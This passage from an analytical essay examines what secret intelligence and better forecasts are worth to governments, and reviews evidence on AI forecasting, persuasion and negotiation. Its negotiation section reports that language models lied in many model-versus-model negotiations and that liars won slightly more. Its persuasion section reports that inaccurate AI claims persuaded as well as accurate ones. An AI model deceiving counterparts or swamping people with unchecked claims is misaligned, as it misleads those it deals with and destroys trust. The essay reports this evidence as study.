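American codebreakers gradually regained the access to Japanese messages that they had lost because of Yardley's book. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the Navy "borrowed" ciphers and keys from a Japanese consulate before they came into use. The Army solved Japan's first diplomatic cipher machine soon after starting work on it in 1936, and in 1940 it solved the successor, which the Americans called Purple. During the negotiations of 1941, leaders in Washington could therefore read much of what Tokyo told its ambassador. They knew that the talks were failing and that war was close, but the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December still surprised them.

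The main reason is that Tokyo did not tell its diplomats about the attack, so their telegrams could not reveal it. The Japanese navy planned the attack, and the Americans could hardly read its main code. The carriers also kept radio silence as they crossed the Pacific. A few diplomatic messages did contain hints. In September Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where each warship lay in the harbour. But Japanese consulates were reporting on ships in many ports, and Washington did not send this message to the commanders in Hawaii.

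The last clue arrived on the morning of the attack, when Tokyo told its ambassador to deliver its final note at exactly 1 p.m. Washington time, soon after dawn in Hawaii. An American officer saw what this might mean, but the army sent its warning by commercial telegraph, and it reached the commander in Hawaii after the bombing. Markle cites the historian Ronald Lewin's conclusion that the Americans had not yet developed adequate ways to evaluate and distribute decrypts.

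An excellent advisor with access to all these messages might have connected the consulate's reports with the hour of delivery. Hindsight can make this seem likelier than it was, since most of the evidence pointed to an attack in South-East Asia, which Japan also attacked. The telegrams were less useful to Washington in 1941 than they had been to Hughes in 1921, because the men who wrote them did not know where and when Japan would strike, whereas the delegates in 1921 had to know the one number Hughes needed.

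### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments, made a secret deal with the CIA in 1951, according to Gizmodo. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, each took half of the company's shares on 12 June 1970. The CIA became sole owner on 30 June 1994, and the company lasted until 2018. Its secret owners rigged the machines so they could easily break the codes. Daily Sabah (2020) reports that Crypto sold to some 120 countries, and that in the 1980s roughly 40% of the foreign communications that American codebreakers processed came from its machines.

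This 40% is a share of the traffic the Americans processed, not of all the traffic foreign governments sent. The Soviet Union and China, Washington's main rivals, never bought the machines. But the agencies could read most of what some customers sent. Spyscape's *The Spy Heist of the Century*, citing Crypto Museum, says they decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages in 1988, or 80–90% of Iran's traffic.

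Egypt was another customer, and during the 1978 Camp David peace talks American codebreakers read what President Sadat's delegation sent home to Cairo. They also monitored Iran's leaders during the hostage crisis that began in 1979. Argentina also used the machines.

The operation did not warn Washington that a revolution would overthrow the Shah of Iran, or that students would then seize the American embassy in Tehran, because revolutionaries and students do not use government cipher machines. The United States could read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis, yet the hostages remained captive for 444 days. In 1986 the United States intercepted messages in which Libyan officials congratulated themselves on bombing a Berlin discotheque, but it had not prevented the bombing.

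A CIA history calls Crypto "the intelligence coup of the century", the Daily Herald reports. The agency was judging its own work, and most of the public story comes from that history and a German oral history. The claim is plausible as a judgment about intelligence collection, because the operation ran for decades and its targets paid for the machines that exposed them. It is much less clear whether the intelligence changed many outcomes. Sadat's telegrams would have helped Jimmy Carter, who was mediating at Camp David, judge how far Egypt could move, but there is no way to know whether the talks would have ended differently without them.

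### Two attempts to measure the value of secrets

Economists have estimated the value of secret information in industry and on the stock market. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, linked the information that East German informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989 to each industry's total factor productivity, the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Industries that received more information closed more of the productivity gap with West Germany. They estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

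A draft from 2017 gave a smaller overall figure, 10.3%. ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, cites that draft as finding that spying raised productivity in electronics by 41% and returned more than 500 times its cost. Any such estimate is weakened by East Germany having chosen where to spy. If it used informants to get technology for industries it was also favouring with investment, some of the apparent gain might be due to the investment.

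Most of the benefit came from relatively few valuable pieces of information, and it was larger in industries that were already close to the West German level. A factory that can almost make a component gains more from a stolen design than one that lacks the tools. Twenty years of stolen technology narrowed East Germany's productivity gap but did not close it. By the end of the Cold War, West Germany was still 3.6 times as productive, by ITIF's figures. Applied to that gap, the published estimate implies that the ratio would have been about 4.2 without the spying.

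Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, in *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information*, studied companies that stood to gain if an American-backed coup removed a government that had nationalised their property. Naked Capitalism's *How Much Are the NSA and CIA Front Running Markets* (2013) quotes an early draft's rules for choosing the coups. Each coup needed a timeline based on CIA documents and at least one secret authorisation by an intelligence agency or head of state. The economists checked how the companies' shares moved, relative to their normal expected performance, in the days after officials secretly approved a coup.

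After a coup was secretly approved, the shares of a fully nationalised company rose by an average of 9% over four days and more than 13% over sixteen. These approvals accounted for more of the total rise than the coups themselves. Shares did not react in the case of the failed operation against Cuba, which was poorly executed and widely publicised. The averages rest on the few coups that meet the conditions, but the timing is hard to explain unless someone who knew of the decisions traded on them or passed them on. The profit went to private investors, and the trades meant that the government's secret had leaked.

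### When secret knowledge pays

Ferris thinks that diplomatic intelligence usually provides "first-rate information on third-rate issues", or knowledge that nobody can apply. He finds it more directly useful in bargaining, when every party must act on the same issues. Hughes was in this position. He had a narrow question, he had to decide within weeks whether to hold out, and the Japanese did not know he was reading their instructions. The economic cases are similar. An East German engineer wanted a particular design for a product he already had orders to make, and an investor deciding whether to buy needed to know only whether Washington had approved a coup. Both profited because others did not know what they had learned. Crypto's customers were also unsuspecting, but the intelligence from their machines was most useful when Washington already had a negotiation or crisis to manage.

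A strategic advisor could sometimes answer such questions without stolen information, as the *New York Times* did when it guessed Japan's lowest terms. But with only a guess, Hughes would have had to decide how much of the treaty to risk on it.

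## What is a better forecast worth to a government?

The value of information is how much having it improves the expected outcome of a decision. The Japanese telegrams of 1921 were worth something to Hughes only if they changed what he did. If he would have held out for 10:6 anyway, they gave him only confidence. A better forecast likewise helps a government only when it leads to a better decision, and how much it helps depends on what is at stake.

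### A warning system for a border

Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a neighbour will attack a border province. The government would lose 100 in an unopposed attack. Reinforcing the province costs 10 and prevents the loss. Without a forecast, the government can reinforce every year and pay 10 a year, or never reinforce and lose an average of 0.05 × 100 = 5 a year, so it does better not to reinforce.

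Suppose the government has a warning system that sounds an alarm before 80% of attacks, but also in 10% of the years when no attack is coming. Alarms come in 13.5% of years (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1), so reinforcing after each one costs an average of 1.35 a year. Missed attacks cost another 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1. The total is 2.35, which makes the system worth 2.65 a year. A better system, with 95% hits and 2% false alarms, cuts the total to about 0.92. Perfect foresight cuts it to 0.5, because the government must still pay for reinforcements in years when an attack is coming.

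In this example, therefore, no forecast can be worth more than 4.5 a year. The mediocre system provides 59% of that and the better one 91%, so a perfect forecast would be worth only about 0.4 more than the better system's. If most decisions were like this one, a superhuman forecaster would be only slightly more useful than a good human one.

If the stakes are higher and an unopposed attack would cost 1,000, a government without a forecast reinforces every year and pays 10. The 80% system is worthless in this case, because the government does better to reinforce even when the system gives no warning. There is still a 1.2% chance of attack, which means an expected loss of about 12. The 95% system is reliable enough for the government not to reinforce when it gives no warning, which saves nearly 7 a year. The table gives the average yearly cost if the government makes the best use of each system.

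| Warning system | Attack would cost 100 | Attack would cost 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 |
| 80% hits, 10% false alarms | 2.35 | 10 |
| 95% hits, 30% false alarms | 3.58 | 5.83 |
| 95% hits, 2% false alarms | 0.92 | 3.17 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Diminishing returns thus begin only once a forecast is good enough to act on. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) reviews and extends economists' work on when the first small amount of information is worth nothing. Governments already guard against many of the worst dangers all the time, whatever their analysts currently expect. A superhuman advisor might let them stop paying for some of that protection if its forecasts were much more reliable, but a slight improvement would not be enough.

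### Blackwell's theorem

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for everybody. His test is whether adding random noise to the first source could turn it into the second. The system with 95% hits and 2% false alarms passes this test against the one with 80% hits and 10% false alarms. Randomly suppressing about 16% of its alarms and adding an alarm in about 8.5% of its silent years would give it the same rates as the other system.

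*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that if one source is a noisy version of another, everyone who updates their beliefs correctly will do at least as well with the cleaner source. This holds whatever they believed beforehand and whatever they stand to lose. Conversely, if one source is at least as good as another for everyone, the second must be a noisy version of the first. The first claim is true because anyone with the cleaner source could add the noise themselves. Having no information is the extreme case of noise, so a lone decision-maker never loses by having more information, provided it is free, because she can ignore it.

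Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked in this way. In the table, the system with 30% false alarms is worse than the 80% system when an attack would cause a loss of 100, but much better when the loss would be 1,000. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a textbook, contrasts Blackwell's universal ranking with working out what each source is worth for one particular decision. A government choosing between advisors will usually have to do the second.

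Blackwell's guarantee also assumes that the user draws the right conclusions. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) shows that more informative data can do harm when a decision-maker follows a rule that is not the best response to the evidence. Suppose the border province had a poor system, with 50% hits and 25% false alarms. After an alarm, the chance of attack would be about 9.5%, below the 10% at which reinforcing becomes worthwhile when the loss is 100, so the government should ignore the alarms. If it obeyed them all, its average cost would be 5.13, compared with 5 if it had no system. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) describes this kind of overreaction, in which people too readily abandon what they would have done without the evidence. Some errors in reading evidence are milder and never leave people worse off than if they had learned nothing.

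### When rivals know what you know

The border example assumes that the attacker's plans don't depend on what the defender knows. But a rival government can change its plans when it finds out how much its opponent knows, and then information can hurt the side that has it.

Better information can leave both the player who has it and the other player worse off, as a simple card game shows. Two players say in turn whether a face-down card is red or black, and the second hears the first's answer. If their answers match, each gets 2 points, whether or not they are right. If the answers differ, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best to name the other colour, because each player then has an even chance of 6, an average of 3, while matching gives only 2. But if the first player has looked at the card and the second knows this,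 the second expects the first's answer to be right and copies it, so both get 2.

The first player has lost 1 by becoming better informed. He would like to promise to name a colour at random, but the second player has no reason to believe him, because if she did and named the other colour, he could name the right one and take all 6. If he looks at the card secretly, she names the other colour as before and he gets 6, so he gains 3 instead of losing 1. Hughes had a secret look at the Japanese instructions.

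In *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014), Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues prove that, unless there are limits on how a game may change, almost any game can be altered slightly so that a player has more information but does worse. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) describes a game in which one player can pay for a chance to learn the other's move. If this spying becomes too cheap, the other player retreats to a safe move that leaves both players with nothing. The spy would do better if he could commit to not looking.

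Such losses cannot happen in a strictly zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Some battles come close to that, but most disputes between states do not, because fighting destroys things both sides would rather keep, as in Fearon's model. A state known to have an outstanding advisor might therefore find that other governments avoid complicated deals with it, and lose some bargains that would have benefited both sides.

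### The forecasting tournaments

The room for better forecasts depends on how well people already forecast. The best evidence comes from a series of tournaments that IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Five university teams competed to assign the most accurate probabilities to more than 500 possible events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office in Italy before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won every year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the project studied over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers.

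IARPA used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each possible outcome and the result (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. Forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

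In experiments inside the tournament, the project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about 45 minutes of training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). The training taught them, among other things, to ask how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that training of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% across all four years.

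For the second year, the project put the 60 best forecasters from the first year into five teams and called them superforecasters. They stayed far ahead, though their scores should have slipped back towards the average if they had merely been lucky. On questions open for at least a month, they were about as accurate in the first week as untrained people working alone were in the last week. The superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first week (lower is better), while the untrained group scored 0.46 in the first week and 0.26 in the last. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, so a government might have gained weeks or even months of warning. The comparison is rough, because forecasters chose which questions to answer.

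By its own account, quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. Part of this margin came from how it combined the forecasts. Its best formula gave more weight to people with good records and to recent forecasts, then pushed the average towards 0 or 100%. The push makes sense because people who lean towards "yes" for different reasons have more evidence together than any one of them has.

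### Did amateurs beat the analysts?

The evidence that superforecasters were more accurate than intelligence analysts who could see classified information is weaker than it sounds, according to *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), which re-examined the original study. The widely repeated claim is that the superforecasters were about 30% more accurate. If that were true, it would mean that skill at forecasting was worth more than access to secrets.

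The analysts in that study traded in a prediction market, where contracts pay out if an event happens and their price serves as a probability. The study compared this market with the project's most accurate formula for combining forecasts from superforecasters and thousands of ordinary volunteers. Although that formula was picked from many after the results were known, several others did almost as well, so luck in the choice is less of a concern. But the analysts' market performed about as well as a market among the project's volunteers, and a simple average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts.

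Most of the 30% may therefore reflect a better way of pooling opinions. One commenter on the review added that the analysts may have treated the market as a game, or as a break from their own subjects, which would make it a poor test of expertise. The only study that technicalities and colleagues found comparing a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts gave the forecasters an advantage of about 3%. The forecasters still performed impressively for amateurs using public information. Their performance suggests that a government could cheaply improve its forecasts by training its analysts and combining their estimates better, before buying any new machine.

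### The Canadian record

Those tournaments tested analysts on questions that someone else had set. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, instead scored 1,514 forecasts that fifteen Canadian government analysts had made as part of their work, in reports on the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts included numerical probabilities for their forecasts in internal versions of the reports, but not in the versions that went to readers.

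The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always stating the overall frequency of events. IARPA's version of the scale doubles these figures, so the forecasts would score about 0.15 on it. The forecasts were also well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities matched how often the events happened, though the analysts were underconfident. A simple correction, which moved a forecast of 75% to 90%, for example, cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes tested this correction on the same forecasts they fitted it to, and warned other agencies against copying it without studying their own records first.

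Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, accepted that the result was good but doubted that it showed how well analysts handle hard questions. More than half of the forecasts had almost perfect scores, which suggests that many of the questions were easy. About 96% concerned events less than a year away. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, forecasts often looked five years ahead or more, and even the best forecasters explained only about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadian analysts.

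A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), answers part of this objection. It found similarly good calibration in 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely", and little sign that easy topics were the main reason. It cannot show that the same analysts would do well over five or ten years, and strategic decisions often depend on events that far ahead.

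Tetlock and Mellers report that their best teams scored about as well as the Canadians over similar periods. These scores are a reasonable guide to how good the best human forecasting is within a year, and so to what a superhuman forecaster would have to beat. Many short-term questions leave little room for improvement. There is more room early in a question's life, when the superforecasters still scored 0.25, and probably more still over longer periods.

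### Putting a price on accuracy

The tournaments and the Canadian study measured how close stated probabilities came to what happened, not whether any government made better policy as a result. A more accurate forecaster is not always more useful. In the border example, a system that never sounded an alarm would be wrong in only 5% of years, while the one with 80% hits and 10% false alarms would be wrong in 10.5%. Yet the system that sounds alarms is worth 2.65 a year, and the one that never does is worth nothing. Tetlock and Mellers make a similar point about the Brier score, which penalises missing a major event no more than a false alarm with an equally large error in the forecast probability. They remark that analysts who were wrong only once could not expect public acclaim if they had missed a third world war.

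Tetlock and Mellers compare the tournament's cost of $5 million a year with the budget of the US intelligence agencies, which was $54.6 billion in 2011, and cite a press report that the tournament's forecasts were more accurate than the agencies'. But much of that budget pays for collecting secrets, and the comparison doesn't show what the additional accuracy was worth. Tetlock and Mellers also argue that scoring forecasts is worth the trouble because intelligence analysis informs decisions worth trillions of dollars.

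If a decision puts $1 trillion at risk, a forecast that improves the expected outcome by 0.1% of that amount is worth $1 billion. It is harder to show that a forecast would bring that improvement. Economists could estimate the value of stolen technology to East Germany, or of coup secrets to investors, because they could measure factory output and share prices, but foreign policy rarely has a comparable measure.

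Estimating the value of a better forecast takes a lot of guesswork, as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961 shows. The joint chiefs of staff, whom President Kennedy had asked to assess the plan, put its chances at about 30%. But they wrote that it had "a fair chance of success", which Kennedy allegedly took to mean better odds. Mellers and colleagues suggest that a number might have prevented the blunder. Perhaps it would have, but the number was worth something only if it would have led Kennedy to cancel or change the invasion. He might have gone ahead anyway, since a 30% chance of removing Fidel Castro could have seemed worth taking. To value the forecast, a historian would have to know what Kennedy would have done with the number and how Cuba would have turned out as a result.

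### Rare events, vague questions and warnings that work

Wars are rare, which makes it hard to tell good forecasters of war from mediocre ones. With a 5% chance of attack each year, the border province would suffer about five attacks in a century. The 80% system would predict four of them on average and the 95% system nearly five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. False alarms would show the difference more clearly, since the first system would produce nine or ten over the century and the second about two. But if a government judged its analysts mainly by their false alarms, they would learn to withhold warnings.

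Tournaments get around this problem by asking hundreds of short-term questions, in the hope that people who do well on them will also do well on the rare, important ones. That is plausible, but a good record on elections and exchange rates is only indirect evidence of skill at predicting surprise attacks. Near misses also make the scoring less certain. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of a question about whether Chinese and Japanese forces will have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. If the date passes without one, a forecaster who said "very unlikely" scores better than one who thought a clash likely, even though one nervous junior officer might have started it.

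Vague wording is a more ordinary obstacle to scoring forecasts. About a fifth of the Canadian forecasts with numbers attached were worded too loosely to tell clearly whether they had come true. To score 99 forecasts from 41 American intelligence reports, Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, had to ask other experienced analysts what probability each passage implied. These readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, found that readers whose own forecasts were accurate also extracted accurate forecasts from the reports, so the scores may have measured the readers' skill more than the reports' accuracy.

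Agencies could do much more to find out how accurate their forecasts are. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* that systematic scoring is more feasible and more desirable than most people in the field assume. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman say in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many American intelligence officials resist scoring and prefer to have reviewers judge the quality of the analysis. Relying on reviewers is a problem because the agencies have hardly tested whether their approved methods of analysis improve accuracy, as Mandel and Tetlock (2018) point out in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*.

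Better record-keeping would still not solve the problem that a warning can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose an analyst gives an attack a 90% chance, the government reinforces the border, and the neighbour sees the troops and calls the attack off. The analyst gets a Brier score of 1.62, close to the worst possible, for what may have been the most valuable forecast of the year. An analyst who gave the same attack a 10% chance would score 0.02. Volunteers in a research tournament rarely face this problem because governments do not move troops in response to their forecasts, but a trusted advisor would face it constantly.

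One way around this problem is to make conditional forecasts, such as a 90% chance of attack if the border stays as it is and a 5% chance if it is reinforced. Leaders need this kind of forecast when choosing between options. Mandel and Barnes left conditional judgements, which made up 15% of those in the Canadian reports, out of their scoring. Even with careful records, a government can check only the forecast for the option it chose.

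## How good are AI systems at strategic tasks now?

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. In text conversations, they change strangers' minds more than trained debaters do. It is less clear whether they negotiate better than skilled humans, and there is much less evidence about how good they are at strategy itself.

This pattern exists partly because some tasks are easier to score than others. Pruet and colleagues conclude from the past decade that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, will master any task with a measurable result, given enough data and computing power. They add that progress has mostly come on problems with clear right and wrong answers. Their rule is too sweeping to be considered established, but it fits the results so far. Researchers can score thousands of forecasts within weeks, but they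 can't rerun a real crisis to see whether different advice would have led to a better outcome.

### Forecasting

ForecastBench tests how well AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events, and the Forecasting Research Institute keeps adding new questions to it. Software generates its "dataset" questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics. Its "market" questions come from prediction platforms and more often call for judgement about one-off events. In the first comparison, in 2024, expert forecasters clearly beat the best model.

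By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first AI to do so. In April, the best AI's error on those questions had still been about 50% larger than the superforecasters', according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models, and uses another model to weigh their reasoning and produce a final probability.

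The human data in this comparison are weak. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since. The Institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions but accepts that the comparison grows less reliable over time. *The copier line*, an analysis of the published data, notes that the superforecasters' market score is based on only 57 resolved questions. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters object that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps more than judgement. One adds that if enough AI systems enter, one of the systems will eventually get ahead by chance. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm and has an interest in the result, but the objections are fair. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn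 2026.

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoids the problem of an old human baseline by giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time. In spring 2026 it compared ten of its professional forecasters, the Pros, with the best ten of 173 bots on 99 questions. It pooled each group's forecasts and scored the bots relative to the Pros, with zero meaning that the two groups did equally well. The bots scored −1.25, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the latest score as −0.26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The best individual forecasters were still human, but only four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

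An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition, for the first time on 5 September 2026. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds entered and that AI systems also came second and fifth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But the Cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the bots only matched the Pros, who are a stronger test.

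Good evidence therefore supports parity over a few months, but superhuman accuracy remains contested. It is also unclear how much further anyone could improve, since some events may be as unpredictable as the weather more than about 15 days ahead.

AI forecasts are already much faster and cheaper than human ones. The Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while the startup FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. A foreign ministry with the budget for ten human forecasts could instead buy thousands of AI forecasts of similar accuracy.

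Some developers have also made money from their forecasts, which is closer to a test of usefulness than a score is. FutureSearch gained 6% on $100,000 between June and September by betting where its AI disagreed with the market. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That return is weak evidence of how the average bot performs, because developers who lose money rarely get press coverage.

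### Leaked answers and harder questions

Claims that AI matches superforecasters are less convincing when they rest on tests that use past questions, because a model that searches the web for background may find an article written after the event that reveals the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, describes one such test on 177 questions. A language model had a Brier score of 0.0999, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). A statistical correction improved the model's score to 0.0934, but the researchers did not apply the same correction to the crowd.

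The questions in ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments are about future events, so AI systems can't look up the answers. They might still find other people's forecasts, and copying a good crowd is a different skill from forecasting. Metaculus therefore hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. This makes its comparison more convincing than ForecastBench's comparison on market questions, which come from platforms that publish their users' forecasts.

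The Cup's questions covered about four months, and those in the spring comparison with the Pros resolved between January and May. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI startup Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years. Good AI forecasters have not existed long enough to test this properly.

Leaders need conditional forecasts when choosing between options, but AI systems seem to be weaker at these. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. In November 2026 the experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters, and would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person.

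Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a government. Suppose war is more likely in years when a state mobilises its army. Mobilising may provoke war, or states may mobilise because war is already likely, and a leader deciding whether to mobilise needs to know which. Alexander describes an experiment in which the Institute is testing AI on such causal questions in Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows. The game is much simpler than the real world, but the experiment could show how much less accurate AI is at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones.

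Alexander adds that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving, that year, one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous unsolved questions in mathematics. A government that used these forecasters to plan for competition in AI would be relying on them for one of the subjects they predict least accurately.

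### Persuasion

The best evidence for superhuman skill is in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of the experiments, participants recruited online rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Half the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes.

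The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics by vote, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group of humans moved people, compared with an unrelated chat, and how many more points AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | Additional shift from AI |
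|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, and showed them what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. After eight hours of this, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points, and their small improvement could have been due to chance.

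The AI won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell when their partner was wrong. A foreign minister with staff to check claims, and no need to read 300-word replies, might be much harder to overwhelm.

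The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects faded quickly. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, AI's effect on the attitudes of those who replied had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

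This is good evidence that AI is superhuman at persuading strangers by text in a single sitting. That ability would be useful for influencing foreign publics if the conversations could be repeated. The evidence does not show that AI could persuade a government. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that results may differ face to face or between people who already know each other.

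### Negotiation

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on exercises from MBA negotiation courses at an American business school. Each side's private instructions set what every possible deal was worth to it and what it would get if the talks failed. Each negotiator's score is their share of the "pie", the total gain from reaching a deal instead of walking away.

In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, OpenAI's GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus from the deal against students who had just finished a negotiation course. GPT-5 was always the buyer, so some of its advantage may have come from its role.

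The other exercise was a job offer negotiation with several terms, so both sides could gain by trading concessions across terms. Over 40 negotiations, with the roles balanced, the students won 53.8% and GPT-5 46.2%, a difference that could be chance. Zhu and colleagues had given GPT-5 software that prompted it to track the other side's preferences and plan each round, and the students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation. This result, which shows no advantage for the AI, is the more relevant of the two for states because most diplomatic talks involve several issues.

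Even the larger advantage in the property talks would be modest in the earlier example of two states with a bargaining range from 50 to 70. An even split would give state A 60, and a negotiator who won 60.3% of the range would get A about 62.

Some models were better than people at finding deals that suited both sides. In another job negotiation, pairs of students achieved 87.4% of the maximum joint gain, while two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0%, or 90.3% with the additional software. Two copies of one model may interpret each other's messages unusually well, so this doesn't show how well GPT-5 would cooperate with a foreign diplomat.

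In negotiations between models, AI judges found lies in about 40% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to win slightly larger shares, and those that left their opponents with a worse impression also tended to win more. Lying has no later consequences in a single classroom exercise, but states negotiate with the same partners for decades, and a diplomat who wins a little more each time by lying may lose those partners' trust.

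*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 9,840 negotiations among nine models. Its design is closer to Fearon's account of private information, with two types of buyer, high and low. The experiments also vary who makes the first offer and how patient the negotiators are. They cannot show whether AI bargains better than people, because every negotiator was a model.

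AI systems have therefore not been shown to negotiate at a superhuman level. GPT-5 did better than trained students when negotiating over price, but neither side clearly won when there were several issues. Newer models may do better. Professional diplomats might also do better than students, although Zhu and colleagues cite research suggesting that trained students perform about as well as professional negotiators.

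### Strategy against opponents

The board game Diplomacy tests several parts of strategic advice at once. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then move simultaneously. They need allies but can also betray them. In 2022 Meta entered an AI system called Cicero anonymously in an online league. Across 40 games it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Its play was impressive but not superhuman. Cicero also had advantages that no state's advisor has, including fixed rules, an agreed measure of who was winning and a large archive of past games to learn from.

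Mazarr's 2026 trials of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini were closer to real statecraft but much less rigorous. He gave the models strategy scenarios, had them react to one another's moves and then discussed the lessons with them. The slide towards conflict described earlier came from only a few scenarios and a few models, so he calls the evidence anecdotal. Trials on this scale can show that models sometimes escalate, but not how often they do or whether different instructions would have stopped them.

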